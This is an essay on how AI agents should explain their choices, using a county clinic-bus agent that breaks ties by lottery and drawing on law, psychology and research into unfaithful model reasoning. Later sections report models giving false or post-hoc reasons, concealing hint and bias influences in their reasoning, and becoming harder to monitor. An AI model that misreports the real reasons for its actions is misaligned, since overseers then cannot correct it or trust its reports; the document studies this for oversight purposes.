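An agent that talks to residents can easily commit the county to policies nobody there has considered. Suppose it tells one caller that the bus goes where more elderly people live, and another that it goes where the roads are clear. Both callers may rely on what they heard. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's website chatbot misinformed him about a refund. The county should therefore let the agent give only reasons the county is prepared to follow.

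### When a hunch is not enough

American police need grounds they can state before they search someone in the street. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Terry v. State of Ohio* (1968). In 1963 a Cleveland detective, Martin McFadden, noticed two men on a street corner and later couldn't say exactly why. He had patrolled the area for 30 years, and they "didn't look right" to him, so he watched them. The men took turns walking to look into the same shop window, about a dozen times in total, and conferred after each trip. McFadden suspected that they were planning a robbery. He stopped them and a third man, patted them down, and found two guns.

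The Court upheld the search. Under Chief Justice Warren's opinion, excerpted in Oregon State University's *Exceptions to the Warrants Rule*, an officer must justify the intrusion with "specific and articulable facts" rather than a hunch, so that a neutral judge can assess those facts afterwards.

McFadden did act on a hunch at first, but he only watched. By the time he touched anyone, he had facts he could state. The same approach would suit many AI systems. If a model flags a patient without explanation, a nurse can check on the patient, which does no harm and may produce reasons the nurse can state.

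The Court's standard is objective. A judge asks whether the facts the officer knew would have justified the search to a reasonable person, even if he searched for a different reason. The Supreme Court confirmed this for traffic stops in *Whren v. United States* (1996). The officer therefore needs a justifying reason, but it doesn't have to be the operative one.

An arbitrary pick fails even this test. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police had a warrant to search a tavern whose bartender they suspected of selling heroin. They patted down all the customers and found heroin on one, Ventura Ybarra. The Supreme Court held that the search was unlawful because the officers knew nothing about him except that he was there. Choosing one customer by lot would not have made the search lawful, since the officers would have known no more about that customer.

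The county can draw lots for the bus because the bus can't serve both valleys, so somebody loses whatever the agent does. The police could have left Ybarra alone, and he had a right to that unless they had a reason to suspect him. A second-order reason to search somebody doesn't override that right. Bernard Harcourt and Tracey Meares disagree. They would abandon individual suspicion and take the randomised checkpoint as the model of a reasonable search. Police would then have to justify the checkpoint, but not their choice of each person they stop.

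### Whether accuracy can replace an explanation

A machine's hunch, unlike McFadden's, might come with a measured success rate. In *Plausible Cause*, Brennan-Marquez (2017) imagines a program called the Contraband Detector that finds homes likely to contain illegal weapons. It is right 80% of the time, but it uses more than a hundred variables and displays only an address. Police ask a judge for a warrant to search "285 Court St., Apt. 2L", and their only evidence is the program's success rate.

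Brennan-Marquez thinks the judge should refuse. On this view, an accusation can be probable without being plausible, because a plausible accusation has to explain the known facts better than the innocent alternatives do. Suppose 80% of homes using ten times the average amount of electricity have turned out to contain drug laboratories. Everyone can follow the inference from heavy electricity use to a laboratory, but the householder may be a keen cook or run a server at home. A judge who knows only the electricity figure can't compare these possibilities. With the Contraband Detector, the judge doesn't even know which facts the accusation has to explain.

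Courts let police rely on radar guns and drug-sniffing dogs, though officers can't explain how those work either. Brennan-Marquez replies that an officer can often tell from the surroundings when the result is wrong. In one case, a court rejected a well-trained dog's alert, mostly because of sweltering heat and an unfamiliar setting. Police have no comparable way to recognise a false alarm from the Contraband Detector.

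The argument also rests on values other than accuracy. Race, religion or membership of a political group might help to predict crime, and a judge should know if police are using them. People should also be able to foresee what conduct will attract police attention. And officials who expect to explain themselves may behave better even before a judge reviews their explanation. Brennan-Marquez concedes that most cases raise none of these concerns and that machines could in theory decide those cases, but nobody knows beforehand which ones they are.

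Critics answer that all evidence is statistical. An officer who stops a weaving car because the driver may be drunk is relying on a generalisation about why cars weave. Explanations can also hide prejudice. At the trial over New York's street searches, one officer testified that "furtive movements", a common ground for stopping people, could include changing direction or walking in a certain way.

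The critics' best point is that requiring explanations can lead police to search more innocent people. Suppose that searches based on explanations find weapons half the time. To find 80 weapons, police would have to search 160 households, 80 of them innocent. With the Contraband Detector, they would search 100 households, of which 20 would be innocent, 60 fewer than before.

Cox calls the general form of this reply the Better Decision Argument, which holds that people have a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Cox objects that it assumes we know what "better" means. A detector could reach an 80% success rate by concentrating on one poor neighbourhood and missing weapons everywhere else. The success rate can't settle whether this is better than a less accurate search spread across the city, because that is a dispute about values.

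So accuracy is most persuasive when people agree on what counts as a right answer and can test for it. Choosing the needier valley on an ordinary night nearly meets both conditions. *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*, by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, argues that agencies may rely on an AI tool for repeatable tasks if testing shows that it outperforms people. Refusing to use such a tool would almost certainly be arbitrary. But nobody can count how often a tool is right about where to set the national ozone limit, because the Environmental Protection Agency sets only one. For decisions like that, officials have to compare the likely effects of the alternatives.

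The choice may also be less stark than the Contraband Detector makes it seem. *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords* (Selbst, 2017) accepts that probable cause is about explanation but denies that only humans can explain. If the program listed the purchases and deliveries that led to its result, the judge could compare them with innocent possibilities. If it couldn't list them, police could treat the address as McFadden treated his first impression and look for facts they could state. They would give up some accurate hits, but that seems a reasonable trade for keeping police out of homes until they can say why they want to go in.

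### What the law requires after automated decisions

The Contraband Detector is fictional, but companies already score people for credit. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her only that it had given certain data about her equal weight, yet the score it sent her indicated very good credit.

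EU data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. The EU Court of Justice held that this is a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied", mainly so that the person can contest the result. A company can't satisfy it by sending a complex formula or a description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also can't plead that its system is too complicated to explain. But it may be enough to tell the person how far different data about them would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

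Under this ruling, an operator can still explain a pick honestly. Suppose it has one discounted contract left, and two applicants' scores differ by less than the program's margin of error. The operator draws lots, and one applicant loses. It can tell her that her income and payment history put her level with another applicant, that the draw went the other way, and that a score five points higher would have won her the contract outright. This describes the procedure the operator actually applied. If the program had taken whichever applicant came first in a list, the operator would have to tell her that, which is a good reason to build in a lottery.

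What-if answers are harder to work out for an agent that takes many steps among other agents. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) had a language model query a driving simulator. The model could remove a car or make one turn sooner, check how the other cars responded, and write an explanation from the results. In ten driving scenarios, the method raised the perceived correctness of the explanations by at least 7.7% with each of five models. Another language model graded the explanations, so the test doesn't show that passengers or accident victims could use them.

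Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right. When an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, a person affected by it can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the data protection right, this one also covers decisions that aren't fully automated. A truthful answer about a pick might be that the system narrowed the field to two applicants and drew one at random, and that an official approved the result.

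It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. An amending law published on 24 July 2026 delayed many of the Act's rules. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), it postponed Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and access to essential services. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it follows the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the delayed sections include the rules on which systems count as high-risk. Until December 2027, a company could therefore argue that no system counts as high-risk and so none falls under Article 86. The right under data protection law doesn't depend on that classification.

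In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons, or tell them that they can ask for some. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the principal reasons, and citing internal policies or a low score is not enough. The official commentary adds that a lender using a scoring system must disclose the factors that actually counted, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant won't see what they have to do with repaying a loan. So a lender has to give the reasons it acted on, whereas McFadden needed only a justification.

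Suppose a lender has money for one more loan and draws lots between two equally qualified applicants. To be truthful, it must tell the loser that she met its standards, but that it had money for only one loan and she lost the draw. If the lender uses a form with ready-made reasons, it might be tempted to tick "length of employment" instead. That would break the rule that lenders give their actual reasons, and she might stay in a job she dislikes because she thinks a longer work history would help her get a loan.

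None of these rules fits the clinic bus well. The agent makes decisions about valleys rather than identified people, and it may use no personal data. The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that dispatch emergency medical aid, but a routine clinic trip probably doesn't count as that. Even in Europe, these laws might not require the county to give the southern patient an explanation, so the county would have to set its own standard.

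### What AI developers ask of their models

The companies that make the underlying models have also published rules. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised it around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Under versions from 2025, a model could keep a developer's instructions confidential but, by default, was not supposed to mislead users.

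Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows a model to decline a task without giving its reasons but requires it to be open about declining. The model must not hand over deliberately poor work as though it had done its best. Whatever the business deploying it wants, it should tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. The reasoning it writes before an answer should reflect the true reasoning behind its behaviour.

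An agent that followed these principles could stay silent about why it chose the north, but it couldn't claim that the north was needier. Silence makes sense when stating a reason could do harm, for instance by showing someone how to reword a dangerous request. That is rarely true for the clinic agent. It works for the county, which can't correct the agent's choices without knowing how it made them, so the county should ask for more explanation than the developers do.

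The rule about looking for help elsewhere is worth borrowing. A patient in the south may gain more from hearing at four o'clock that the bus isn't coming than from a perfect explanation on Monday. The developers wrote their rule for users, but she may never have communicated with the agent, so the county has to arrange for someone to tell her.

### A record for one night

Before the bus leaves, the agent can fill in a short record that covers most of what people will later ask for. Suppose, as before, that the bus can treat 30 patients in the needier valley and 10 in the other.

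| Entry | Friday's record |
|---|---|
| Options considered | North valley, south valley, both valleys, staying in the garage |
| Options excluded, and why | Both valleys: the drive would exceed the driver's legal hours. Garage: nobody would get treatment |
| What the county didn't know | Which valley had more people waiting. The last survey was eleven months old |
| Why the search stopped | The agent called both pharmacies at 15:10, and neither reported unusual demand. A survey would have delayed the bus until morning, at a cost of 12 patients |
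| Why the choice couldn't wait | The bus had to leave by 17:00 for the staff to hold a clinic that evening |
| How the agent picked | At 16:30 it recorded that an even last digit in the public lottery would mean north. The 16:45 draw ended in 4 |
| What would reopen the choice | Before the bus reaches the fork in the road: a report of urgent cases in the south. After the trip: a new survey, or a change in demand at either pharmacy |

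An engineer can use simple arithmetic to check the decision to stop searching. With a fair draw, 20 patients are treated on average. With a perfect survey, which would always send the bus to the needier valley, only 18 would have been treated because of the delay. If the delay had meant 5 fewer patients treated instead of 12, a perfect survey would have resulted in 25 being treated, and the board could reasonably ask why nobody had tried one.

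The excluded options deserve as much attention as the draw, because the agent may have excluded one for a poor reason. If the agent had ruled out the south because of snow, it would have been claiming a first-order reason, which anyone could check against the weather report. If it drops the south without saying so, it will never go there, however many times it draws lots among the remaining options.

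Software should fill in the times, the phone calls and the draw from its own logs. The model needs to write only why it excluded options and why it ended the search, and it should do so before the draw so that it can't adapt its reasons to the result. Checking whether what it writes is true requires separate tests.

The southern patient doesn't need the whole table. The county could send her something like this:

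> The clinic bus could reach only one valley on Friday. We had no recent survey, and calls to both pharmacies did not show which valley needed it more, so we chose the north valley by drawing lots. If you or a neighbour need care before the next trip, please call us, as we can change the route for an urgent case.

She can act on the last two sentences. The county should leave other patients' details out of the letter, but an inspector can still see the full record, much as a European regulator can see a trade secret that a company withholds from its customer.

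### Matching the explanation to the decision

The county can't ask for this much explanation every time. If the agent makes 400 small choices a day, spending two minutes reading about each one would take someone more than thirteen hours. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* argues that people have to explain only the decisions that call for an explanation, and that the same should be true of AI. When the agent chooses between two pumps with the same fuel, an automatic log is enough, and nobody needs to read it.

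The stakes should determine how much detail the agent records and how closely someone checks it. When the agent should explain a decision depends more on whether the decision can be reversed. An explanation may be soon enough after the bus has left if the bus can still turn round at the fork. But if the county is about to end all clinics in the south and sell the building, a patient needs the explanation before the sale, because she can't do much with it afterwards. She also needs access to someone who can change the decision.

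Large decisions can look small to an agent. It might drop the south from a list of regular stops with one line of code, as easily as it chooses a pump. The designers should therefore sort decisions by their effects on people, not by how long the agent spends on them. They should also list decisions that the agent may never settle by picking, such as whether to accuse a patient of fraud. In those cases, as with Ybarra, the agent can leave the person alone until someone has a reason.

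### Why the choice fell on her

After reading the county's letter, the patient may still feel she hasn't been told why she was the one who went without. *The Right to Explanation* (2022), by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, offers the best basis for her complaint. Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations from institutions for "informed self-advocacy", which means understanding the rules well enough to pursue their interests in advance and to hold decision makers to account when something goes wrong. Someone told only that she lost a draw may seem unable to do either.

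But the letter does tell her what caused her to go without treatment. The bus went north because an even number came up. If she is asking what reason there was to favour northern patients over her, the true answer is that the county knew of none. An invented reason would make it harder for her to advocate for herself. If the county told her that the north has more elderly people, she might spend weeks collecting her neighbours' ages, when reporting how many of them were ill would have helped.

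She can still argue that the county was wrong to treat the valleys as tied. Perhaps the south has no other doctor within an hour's drive, and the agent never considered that. This is a first-order reason, and the county owes her a proper reply to it. The record helps her because she can see from it that nobody looked into other sources of care.

Suppose she finds no such mistake. John Broome has argued that when people have equal claims to something they can't all have, a fair lottery at least gives each claim some weight, because everyone gets an equal chance. The county doesn't know that the claims were equal, so it can't quite offer her this argument, but it can tell her that it had no grounds for ranking her claim lower and that her valley had the same chance as the other.

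That may be little comfort to someone who is ill. More explanation won't help her, but the county could pay for a taxi to the hospital. Or it could adopt a rule that the valley that loses a draw goes first the next time the agent finds no reason to choose between them. The agent would then have a reason to send the bus south that time, and the county could tell her so in advance.

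## Checking that the stated reason is the real one

Friday's record is useful only if it is true, but a model can make up its reasons for excluding an option or ending a search. If a board insists on a reason for every trip, the agent may well give one even when it had none. People also invent reasons, often without noticing.

### Reasons people invent

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which passers-by compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. When the researchers asked why, people described differences between the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, virtually everyone denied that position had influenced them when asked directly.

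Nothing favoured any of the pairs, so these people were picking and could have said so. The question may have discouraged them, because someone asked to compare four products will assume that the products differ.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes the usual lesson of the study, that people can't trust introspection about how they decide, arguing that it misidentifies what introspection is supposed to report. The objection has some merit, since a shopper who says the last pair felt softer may be right about how it felt and wrong only about what caused the choice. But the county board needs to know the cause, because that determines where the bus goes next week.

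People can even explain choices they never made. The psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues had people choose between photographs of faces, secretly switched the photographs, and asked them to explain their choices. People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time. When they didn't notice, they gave detailed, confident reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

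*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the experiment with text. Fifty people chose between pairs of chatbot answers. Four times each, the next page showed them the answer they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. They missed 91% of the 200 switches. One person chose a sensible account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the "specific and accurate information" in the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet. Explanations of switched answers were about as long as explanations of real choices and took about as much time to write, so a reader couldn't have told them apart by length or writing time.

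Such mistakes can also affect later choices. Wu cites an experiment in which researchers secretly reversed people's answers about politics, and this shifted how people intended to vote.

### Explanations that follow the choice

Wu gave 15 language models a similar test. Each model chose between two answers and explained its choice. The experimenter then asked it to say more about why it had preferred the answer it had rejected. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

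Unlike people in the face experiment, the models could reread their first explanation. When the first reply contained only the letter of the chosen answer, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false account 52% of the time, up from 1.5% when the reply included an explanation. Six models almost never accepted it either way. Models were easier to mislead when their original preference was weak, as it is for a clinic agent that can hardly tell two valleys apart.

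Pressure had a larger effect than calm misinformation. When the experimenter correctly named the model's choice but pushed against it, the typical model abandoned the choice about 91% of the time. These models are now old, but a board member still shouldn't ask a leading question like "It was because of the elderly residents, wasn't it?"

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment closer to picking. The researchers let random sampling determine a model's choice in a game and then placed that choice in the conversation. The model's later preference matched that choice about 99% of the time, and its explanations followed it too. If a random draw inside the model sends the bus north, the agent can give reasons for going north, but it could have given reasons for going south just as well. When the researchers instead supplied a secret choice and a reason for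 it beforehand, the model later gave the supplied reason. That supports having the agent write down its reasons before it chooses, although a reason written beforehand may not be the one that determines the choice.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, measured how many more reasons models give when asked for them. Three small models read short profiles of several people or films and chose the one that answered a question. They explained a rejection by naming a fact missing from the profile on 21% of items when they weren't asked for reasons, and on 72.5% when they were. Their accuracy was about 68% in both cases.

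In both conditions, about 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile did contain the fact they called missing. So asking produced about three and a half times as many reasons without making them more reliable. The board can catch this kind of error by reading the profile, but a true reason that had no influence on the decision is harder to catch.

### Influences that written reasoning leaves out

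Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so the board might hope to find the real reasons there. To test whether written reasoning includes them, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

Yanda Chen and colleagues tested this in 2025 with six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long explanation is not a sign that the model has stated its real reason. When training rewarded models for using the hints, they used them more often but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

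Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, some of them released in early 2026. Hints influenced the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. In those runs, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency least often, at 35.5%.

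A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the working text but only about 28.6% of the final answers. The county should therefore save the agent's working text as well as the message it sends to the board. The exact percentages depend on the classification method, and different methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases.

The test is also limited because researchers can look only for the influence they planted. A model that admits to following a hint may still leave out something else that influenced its answer. Oversight may get harder too. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

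### Good arguments for contradictory answers

Models can also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted anything. For *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". They asked each model every question separately, ten times.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no, arguing that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again answered no, this time arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Someone who saw only one of these arguments might accept it. In 200 tries at each question, the model answered no 198 times to the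 first and 126 times to the second.

The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model did much better on one question than on the other, and if its mistakes matched a general bias towards yes or no on questions of that type. By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.5% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.14%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget on 0.04%, or two pairs. The low rates are encouraging, but the test detects unfaithful reasoning only when it leads a model to contradict itself.

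Arcuschin and colleagues admit that a change in wording might instead lead the model to recall different facts and reason honestly from them. But they found that the model's internal activity already partly encoded its bias towards yes or no before the reasoning began.

One of their side results is relevant to demands for more explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of unfaithful pairs rose slightly when it had a larger thinking budget. On some questions that it had declined to answer for lack of information with the small budget, it wrote more with the larger one and made up reasons for answering yes or no.

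### What models can report about their own choices

A model's account of itself may still be informative. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested models on preferences that the researchers had given them. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area, and chose the option with the higher weighted total. The training examples included 50 choices per character but never the weights.

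The researchers used another 50 choices per character to work out which weights each model had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The table shows the correlation between the two sets of weights, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relation. The researchers then trained both models further on examples of correct reports and tested them on characters those examples didn't cover.

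| Weights the model reported | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from example choices, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Learned from example choices, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Already in the model, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Already in the model, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Common sense can't explain the first row, because the weights were random. Versions of the models that had never seen the example choices gave answers almost unrelated to the weights. The last row matters most for the county, because it concerns preferences that nobody deliberately put in the models. People do about as well. The best study of human choices that Plunkett and colleagues cite reports a correlation of about 0.80.

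Still, a correlation of 0.74 leaves almost half of the variation in the weights unexplained. The researchers also don't claim that the models introspected, since learning to choose in a certain way may have taught them to describe themselves that way. They suggest treating such reports as hypotheses for people to test. If the clinic agent reports that it gives age twice the weight of road access, the board can estimate both weights from the agent's past choices and compare them with the report.

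### A judge who tosses a coin

It seems odd to require faithful explanations from machines if people can't give them either. Most versions of this argument rely on human weaknesses, such as bias or poor introspection. Cox gives a stronger version, about a judge who knows exactly why he decided as he did and has no bad motives, but still shouldn't reveal his reasons.

In the example, a self-driving car with nobody inside is speeding towards a broken-down van full of law students at a busy intersection. Turner, a security researcher, can hack the car, but can only make it swerve right, where Primo is riding a bicycle. Turner makes it swerve, the car hits Primo, and Primo sues. Turner pleads public necessity, the defence that someone may cause harm to protect the public from greater harm.

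Judge Hugh Mann thinks two theories of what a judge should do here are equally likely to be correct. On the first, Primo should win, because the defence of public necessity doesn't cover someone who uses another person's body as a mere means. On the second, Turner should win, because public necessity is a complete defence. Both theories imply that the case is easy and that ruling the wrong way, or for the wrong reasons, would be a serious mistake. Given his uncertainty, Mann's options are equally good, so he may rationally toss a coin. If it favours Turner, Mann must then decide what to write.

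| Ruling | If the first theory is correct | If the second theory is correct |
|---|---|---|
| A: Primo wins, because the defence does not cover using a person as a mere means | Right | Obviously wrong |
| B: Turner wins, because public necessity is a complete defence | Obviously wrong | Right |
| B*: Turner wins for the reason in B, and the judge adds that the case was hard and he tossed a coin | Obviously wrong | Obviously wrong |

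Ruling B has an even chance of being right, but ruling B* has no chance, because both theories say that the case is not hard and that a coin should not settle it. The judge is unsure which theory is correct, but he is sure that B* is wrong. If he wants to do what a judge ought to do, he will issue B and not mention the coin. The published reason is then a justifying reason but not the operative one, so the opinion is unfaithful.

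The argument also holds without a tie. If the judge gives the second theory a probability of *p*, ruling B is right with probability *p* and ruling B* is still never right, so admitting the toss is worse for any *p* above zero. The argument also holds if he breaks a tie without a coin, by asking which party can better afford the loss. If he writes that reason down, the ruling is wrong under the first theory because having good health insurance doesn't make people's bodies available for use, and wrong under the second because it distorts a simple rule.

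Cox accepts that judges do sometimes reveal such doubts, but thinks they suffer for it. The argument shows that people who want a human judge because they think only a human can explain a decision faithfully are asking for something that even an ideal judge often wouldn't provide. It doesn't show that hiding the toss is good or that faithful explanations have no value.

### Whether a separate log changes the answer

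The argument depends on treating B and B* as different rulings. Cox defines a ruling as a decision together with the opinion that explains it, so adding a sentence about a coin changes the act to be evaluated under the two theories. This makes sense for courts because later judges apply the reasons in an opinion, and an opinion that mentions a coin would confuse the law on public necessity whichever theory is correct.

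Suppose instead that Judge Mann publishes ruling B and describes the toss in a sealed note that only a judicial inspector can open. The ruling still has an even chance of being right, the inspector gets a faithful explanation, and the law stays clear. The argument gives no reason against writing the note unless doing so is also wrong under one of the theories. But if the losing party could obtain the note, it would start to have the same effects as a sentence in the opinion.

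The clinic agent's log is like the sealed note. It goes to an inspector and isn't part of the bus trip, so Cox's argument gives the agent no reason to leave anything out. The argument doesn't usually apply to the letter to the patient either. Some board members may think it is obviously better to treat forty infections, and others to treat four failing hearts. Both groups care where the bus goes, but neither needs to think the trip went wrong because a letter described a draw honestly. A machine that drafts court opinions would be in Judge Mann's position when it writes for publication, but it could still keep a truthful log.

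The argument also raises a problem for the judge himself. A theory might assess how he reached his ruling as well as what he wrote. On such a theory, ruling B is wrong if he chose it by tossing a coin, even if he keeps quiet about the toss. If both theories were like that, tossing the coin would no longer look rational. The argument therefore needs theories that assess a ruling only by its text. Lawyers do hold such theories, though Primo would surely care how the ruling was reached.

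The comparison between humans and machines depends on who receives the explanation. Requiring the stated reason to be the real one doesn't favour the human in a published opinion. It may favour the machine in a private report to an overseer, because software can record a random draw made outside the model, while nobody can record a judge's thoughts. That advantage is limited to steps the software can record, so the log won't show whether the order of the options influenced the model.

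### Candour and withholding

Cox notes that if the stated reason for a decision isn't the real one, two people who are alike in every stated respect may get different results, and neither can tell why. The legal scholar Micah Schwartzman has defended judicial sincerity, arguing that it lets the public scrutinise judges' reasons. Candour in an AI agent also has a practical use, because engineers can't correct an influence that the agent conceals.

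Others think candour is too much to ask. Mathilde Cohen has argued against requiring legal decision makers to state their actual reasons, and Scott Altman has suggested that judges should perhaps be candid but not introspective. The stockings experiment gives Altman's suggestion some support, since a person who looks harder for a cause may find a more convincing wrong one. An explanation can also expose someone's medical history or show people how to cheat a scoring system.

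These are good reasons to limit who hears the real reason and in how much detail, but they don't justify giving the patient a false one. A court can publish the legal grounds for a ruling without claiming that the judge reached it by reasoning from them.

The county should also not punish the agent for admitting that it guessed. If reviewers mark down every admission and the supplier trains the next version on their marks, the agent may learn to write something else. Plunkett and colleagues mention a similar worry, which leads many researchers to consider it unsafe to train advanced models directly on their written reasoning.

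### Testing one explanation by changing the input

The board can check an agent's stated reason by rerunning it with one detail changed, which it can't do with a judge. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of loan applications that differed in one respect, counted how often the decision flipped, and checked whether the reasoning cited the difference. With Claude Sonnet 4, a sentence saying that the applicant belonged to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points over 2,500 applications. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

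In one pair, the model rejected an applicant, citing their debt-to-income ratio. When only the sentence about religion differed, it approved the loan and said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. A loan officer who read either explanation alone would have had little reason to doubt it.

The county can test a single trip in a similar way. Suppose the agent sent the bus north without drawing lots and said it did so because more people over seventy live there. The board has saved the exact input and can still run the same version of the model. It runs the original input and four altered versions 100 times each. The counts in this table are invented for illustration.

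| Version of the input | Runs that sent the bus north | Most common stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with north listed first | 88 | The north has more people over seventy |
| Irrelevant sentence added about the north | 87 | The north has more people over seventy |
| Age figures swapped between the valleys | 85 | The north has better roads |
| South listed first | 14 | The south has no other doctor nearby |
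| Age figures swapped and south listed first | 12 | The south has more people over seventy |

If the agent had gone north because of age, swapping the ages should have sent it south much more often. The swap reduced the number of northern runs by only 3 when north came first and by 2 when south came first. With 100 runs of each version, differences of about 5 often arise by chance. Swapping the order of the valleys changed the number of northern runs by 74 with the original ages and by 73 with the swapped ones. The agent chose by position, as the shopping agents did earlier, and its stated reason changed to suit whichever valley it had chosen.

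A board that only reran the original input would have missed this. It would have seen the bus go north 88 times, usually with the same explanation, and might have taken that consistency for honesty. The agent went north in 51% of runs with the original ages, averaged over the two orders, so it had no real preference between the valleys and should have drawn lots.

Rastogi tested a model that had rejected a film called *The Hole in the Wall*, giving as its reason that the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence with that information, the model chose the film. Because any edit can attract a model's attention, Rastogi also tried an unrelated sentence of similar length, which had no such effect. In this case, the stated reason had some influence on the model's choice.

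Across many such items, supplying the missing fact changed the choice more than an unrelated sentence did for one group of three small models, but this did not hold up with a second group. The clearest result was that unrelated sentences changed the choice more when Rastogi added them to the candidate the model had criticised than to one it hadn't mentioned. Unless the board also tests an unrelated sentence in the same place, it could mistake this effect for proof that the stated reason was real.

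Some other mistakes are easy to make:

- Changing only the ages proves little if the roads would have sent the bus north anyway, so the board should also change both together.
- An edited input may describe something unlikely. If the board swaps the ages but leaves the pharmacy orders for older people's medicines where they were, the agent may respond to the mismatch.
- The program that reads the results may misread them. An early version of Rastogi's returned the option the model had just rejected in 17% of the responses that could be checked, which would have raised the number of positive findings from four to six. Someone should read a sample by hand.

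To test an agent that takes many steps, the county could simulate a whole day of trips, as Gyevnár and colleagues simulated driving. The results would only be as good as the simulator's model of how patients and staff behave.

Passing these tests wouldn't prove that the agent had given the whole explanation. If swapping the ages had sent the bus south in most runs, whichever valley came first, the board could say that age was one of the agent's real reasons, but there might be others that nobody had thought to test. A failed test is more decisive, and the county should then correct what it told the patient, who may already be acting on that explanation.

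## Judging many choices made by the same system

An agent can explain every trip truthfully and still treat one valley badly over a year. Suppose the clinic agent breaks ties alphabetically, the county knows this, and there are 40 tied nights a year. On any one of those nights, going north because N comes before S is about as good as tossing a coin. But over the year, the south loses all 40 ties. If the county's food bank and mobile library use the same agent, people in the south lose those ties too.

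The problem is that the same people lose repeatedly. Selling the agent to fifty other counties wouldn't make this worse for the first county's southern residents, since each county has its own.

### Why one arbitrary rejection may wrong nobody

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) discuss private employers and lenders that screen applicants with algorithms. They ask what a rejected applicant could mean by calling the decision arbitrary.

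She might mean that the decision was unpredictable. If the employer announced its criteria and then used others, she may have a fair complaint, but it is about something like a broken promise. She might mean that no rule constrained the decision, but an algorithm follows rules, even if nobody understands them. Or she might mean that the decision was unreasonable. Creel and Hellman think this is the most plausible reading, and take it to mean that the method served the employer's aims worse than another method would have. An employer that interviews only people with purple shoelaces is arbitrary in this sense. An employer that draws lots between equally good candidates isn't, although its choice is first-order arbitrary.

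A single mistake doesn't prove that a screening method is arbitrary, because every method makes some. The applicant has to show that the employer had evidence that another method would do better overall. Even then, Creel and Hellman find the complaint odd, because it implies that the employer owes it to her to pursue its own interests efficiently. They think an employer that chooses applicants by their shoelaces is running its business badly but wrongs nobody. Rejecting an applicant for her race wrongs her even if race helps to predict performance, so arbitrariness can't be what makes it wrong.

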